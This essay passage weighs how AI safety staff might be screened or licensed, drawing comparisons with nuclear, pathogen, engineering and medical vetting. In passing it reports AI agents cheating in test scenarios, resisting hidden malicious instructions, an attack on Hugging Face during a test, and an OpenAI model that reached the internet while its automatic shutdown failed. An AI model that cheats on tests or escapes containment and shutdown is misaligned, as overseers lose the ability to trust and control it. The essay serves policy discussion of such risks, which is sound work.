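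Ratings of the models themselves are more confusing. In December 2026 the company Gray Swan published tests of how AI agents behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's latest Astra model cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Hassabis's views on extinction are unlikely to explain both results.

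### Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

The US military has screened people who work with nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, an official reviews each candidate's medical and personnel records, checks their security clearance and interviews them. Candidates have to be technically competent, dependable and emotionally stable, and must not abuse drugs or alcohol. Supervisors continue to monitor those who are accepted, who must also report changes in their health that might affect their work. Because screening can fail, the military also forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon.

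The programme tests knowledge and, above all, reliability. The closest it comes to testing opinion is requiring a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. This was understandable, since officers who might refuse to fire may not deter an enemy. But Hering had noticed, as someone with a security mindset would, that every safeguard he was being taught assumed the president was sane. A laboratory that copied the attitude requirement would risk losing the people most likely to question a release.

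People who pass the screening can still behave badly. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests. They needed 90 per cent to pass, but many believed their careers depended on getting 100. They presumably knew how dangerous the missiles were, but knowing this did not keep them honest when their commanders rewarded perfect scores.

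American law requires the FBI to check everyone with access to listed dangerous pathogens for such things as serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and suspected involvement with terrorist organisations. The checks followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and which the FBI eventually blamed on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. In 2012 the government added a requirement for the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must now assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them, and give staff a way to report worries about a colleague or themselves.

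These assessments concern conduct, trustworthiness and stability, while biosafety training deals with knowledge. Neither depends on a scientist's estimate of how likely the research is to start a pandemic, which virologists disagree about fiercely. The check for terrorist links comes closest to testing opinion, but it concerns involvement with an organisation that uses violence.

There is little evidence that such screening predicts who will do harm. In 2009 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national programme modelled on the nuclear one, partly for that reason. Prediction is difficult because dangerous insiders are so rare. If one worker in a group of 10,000 is dangerous, an assessment that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag about 500 harmless people and may still miss the dangerous one. A laboratory that screened its staff for a similarly rare willingness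 to cause a catastrophe would have the same problem.

### Engineers and doctors

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, months after a gas explosion destroyed a school and killed around 300 people, most of them children. Every US state now licenses engineers. Applicants typically need an accredited degree and about four years of supervised experience, and must pass two exams. The exams test their knowledge, and nobody asks them how likely they think bridges are to collapse. Once licensed, engineers must put public safety first, and a state board can discipline those who don't.

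In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers because their firm had approved a change to the way the walkways hung without checking that it could carry the load. The firm didn't do that calculation even though both men surely believed that a walkway could fall and kill people.

Medicine separates opinion from conduct more explicitly. In Britain, the General Medical Council can act against a doctor on grounds that include misconduct, poor performance, a criminal conviction and ill health that affects their work, and doctors must show every five years that they are still fit to practise. Doctors may hold unpopular opinions about medicine, but they may not deceive patients or give dangerous treatment because of them. Andrew Wakefield is best known for claiming a link between a vaccine and autism, but the council struck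 him off in 2010 for dishonesty and for subjecting children to invasive tests without proper approval.

A defender of belief tests can answer that these professions don't need to ask about opinion because everyone in them already accepts the danger. A medical student who denied that bacteria cause disease would fail the exams. That is a fair point, and an applicant for an AI safety job who didn't know the well-established fact that models sometimes cheat on tests should fail too. But medical exams test whether students know the evidence and can use it, so a student who privately doubts it can still pass. An exam for AI safety jobs could reasonably cover the July incidents, but it couldn't grade applicants' estimates of existential risk, because there is no agreed answer to grade them against.

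### What an employer could test instead

One alternative to a belief test is to ask people to argue for the view they reject. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version in 2011, which he called an ideological Turing test. A sceptic about AI risk would write the case for worry, and a worried person would write the case against it. Judges who hold each view would read the anonymous essays and try to pick out the impostors. Someone who passes understands the view they reject. People gain nothing by hiding their opinion, because the task doesn't depend on it.

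The test has two weaknesses. A language model could write the essay, so the employer would have to hold the exercise in person. The test also favors fluent people, who can describe a danger well and still forget to check the sandbox.

A safety case is more directly about the work. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Operators then had to explain why their own platforms were safe enough for the crew, whereas inspectors had previously mostly checked whether they followed detailed rules.

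For an AI system, the author would name the ways it could cause serious harm, give the evidence against each, and say what result would prove the argument wrong. An author who claims that a model can't leave its test environment needs to have tried to get it out. A colleague would then attack the argument, and the employer could judge the author partly by how they respond.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the fault behind the fire. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

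This is the best evidence here that a belief can ruin safety work. People who were sure of the answer did not look properly for the fault. But their belief was about one aircraft. An employer could detect similar certainty by asking an engineer how their own system might fail, whatever the engineer's p(doom).

A third possible test is whether a person reports faults, including their own. American aviation has encouraged this since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI company could keep a similar record, but simply counting reports would be misleading, because an engineer on a badly designed system has more to report. A better measure compares the reports with what an audit later finds. If an audit finds ten faults in each of two engineers' work, and one engineer had already reported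 eight while the other had reported two, the first is more trustworthy even if both have the same p(doom).

Such a record is useful only if people can report safely. The two researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they spoke to outside evaluators. Whatever the company's real reason was, the dismissals may have made their former colleagues say less. The law may help a little. California already requires frontier developers to protect whistleblowers and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

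### Whether to license the builders

A licence could apply to a company, a model or a person, but American AI rules so far deal only with companies and models. State laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will add independent audits. According to Tam, in *United States*, Congress has considered mandatory evaluations and powers to shut systems down but has passed neither. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a "de facto" licensing system under Trump, which also covers models.

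The strongest argument for licensing companies is that the usual legal remedy, compensation after the harm, would come too late. Common Dreams bases this argument on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Society accepts that rule because insurance and the courts can compensate victims of accidents such as a chemical plant explosion. Nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the state has to act beforehand, with tests and the power to refuse permission.

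Ng, among the fiercest opponents, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that licensing AI was a "colossally dumb" idea that would crush innovation. Like LeCun, he suspected some large companies of using fear of extinction to keep out competitors. He has argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology, just as they regulate a blender or a guided bomb and not the electric motor inside it. His argument works well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, but it is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face, where the harm happened during a test, before anybody had put the model to a use that a government could regulate.

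People's views on licensing don't simply follow their p(doom). Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts his own p(doom) on the low side and prefers to rely on existing laws. He still finds it practical, at least in principle, to require laboratories to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. He questions who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

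Unlike licensing companies, licensing individuals would give more weight to a person's refusal to sign off an unsafe system. Someone who refuses today can expect a more willing replacement, but under individual licensing the replacement would also need a licence and could lose it. Licensing would also keep a record of serious misconduct when a person moved to another laboratory.

The main objection to a licensing exam is that examiners would not know what to ask. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was too immature. America's engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of software engineering. The people best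 able to write an exam work for the companies it would regulate, and they might write it to suit their own methods. Licensing could also become a test of belief if board members who were worried about existential risk, or dismissive of it, marked down candidates who disagreed with them.

These objections are strong against licensing everyone who trains a model, but weaker against extra checks for a few jobs. People who can copy a frontier model's files, or who run tests with its safeguards switched off, could do great damage through malice or carelessness. It seems reasonable to keep checking their reliability, much as the nuclear programme does, and to require that nobody does the most dangerous tasks alone. People who design containment or approve releases should have to defend a safety case before a hostile reviewer. Those who approve releases should also have a record of acting on other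 people's warnings.

Safety staff also need the authority to act. The Future of Life Institute complained that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' consent. When OpenAI's model reached the internet in September, monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown the company expected never happened and staff were confused about what was going on. A laboratory could test candidates for that reviewer's job by staging a false alarm and timing how long they take to stop the run.
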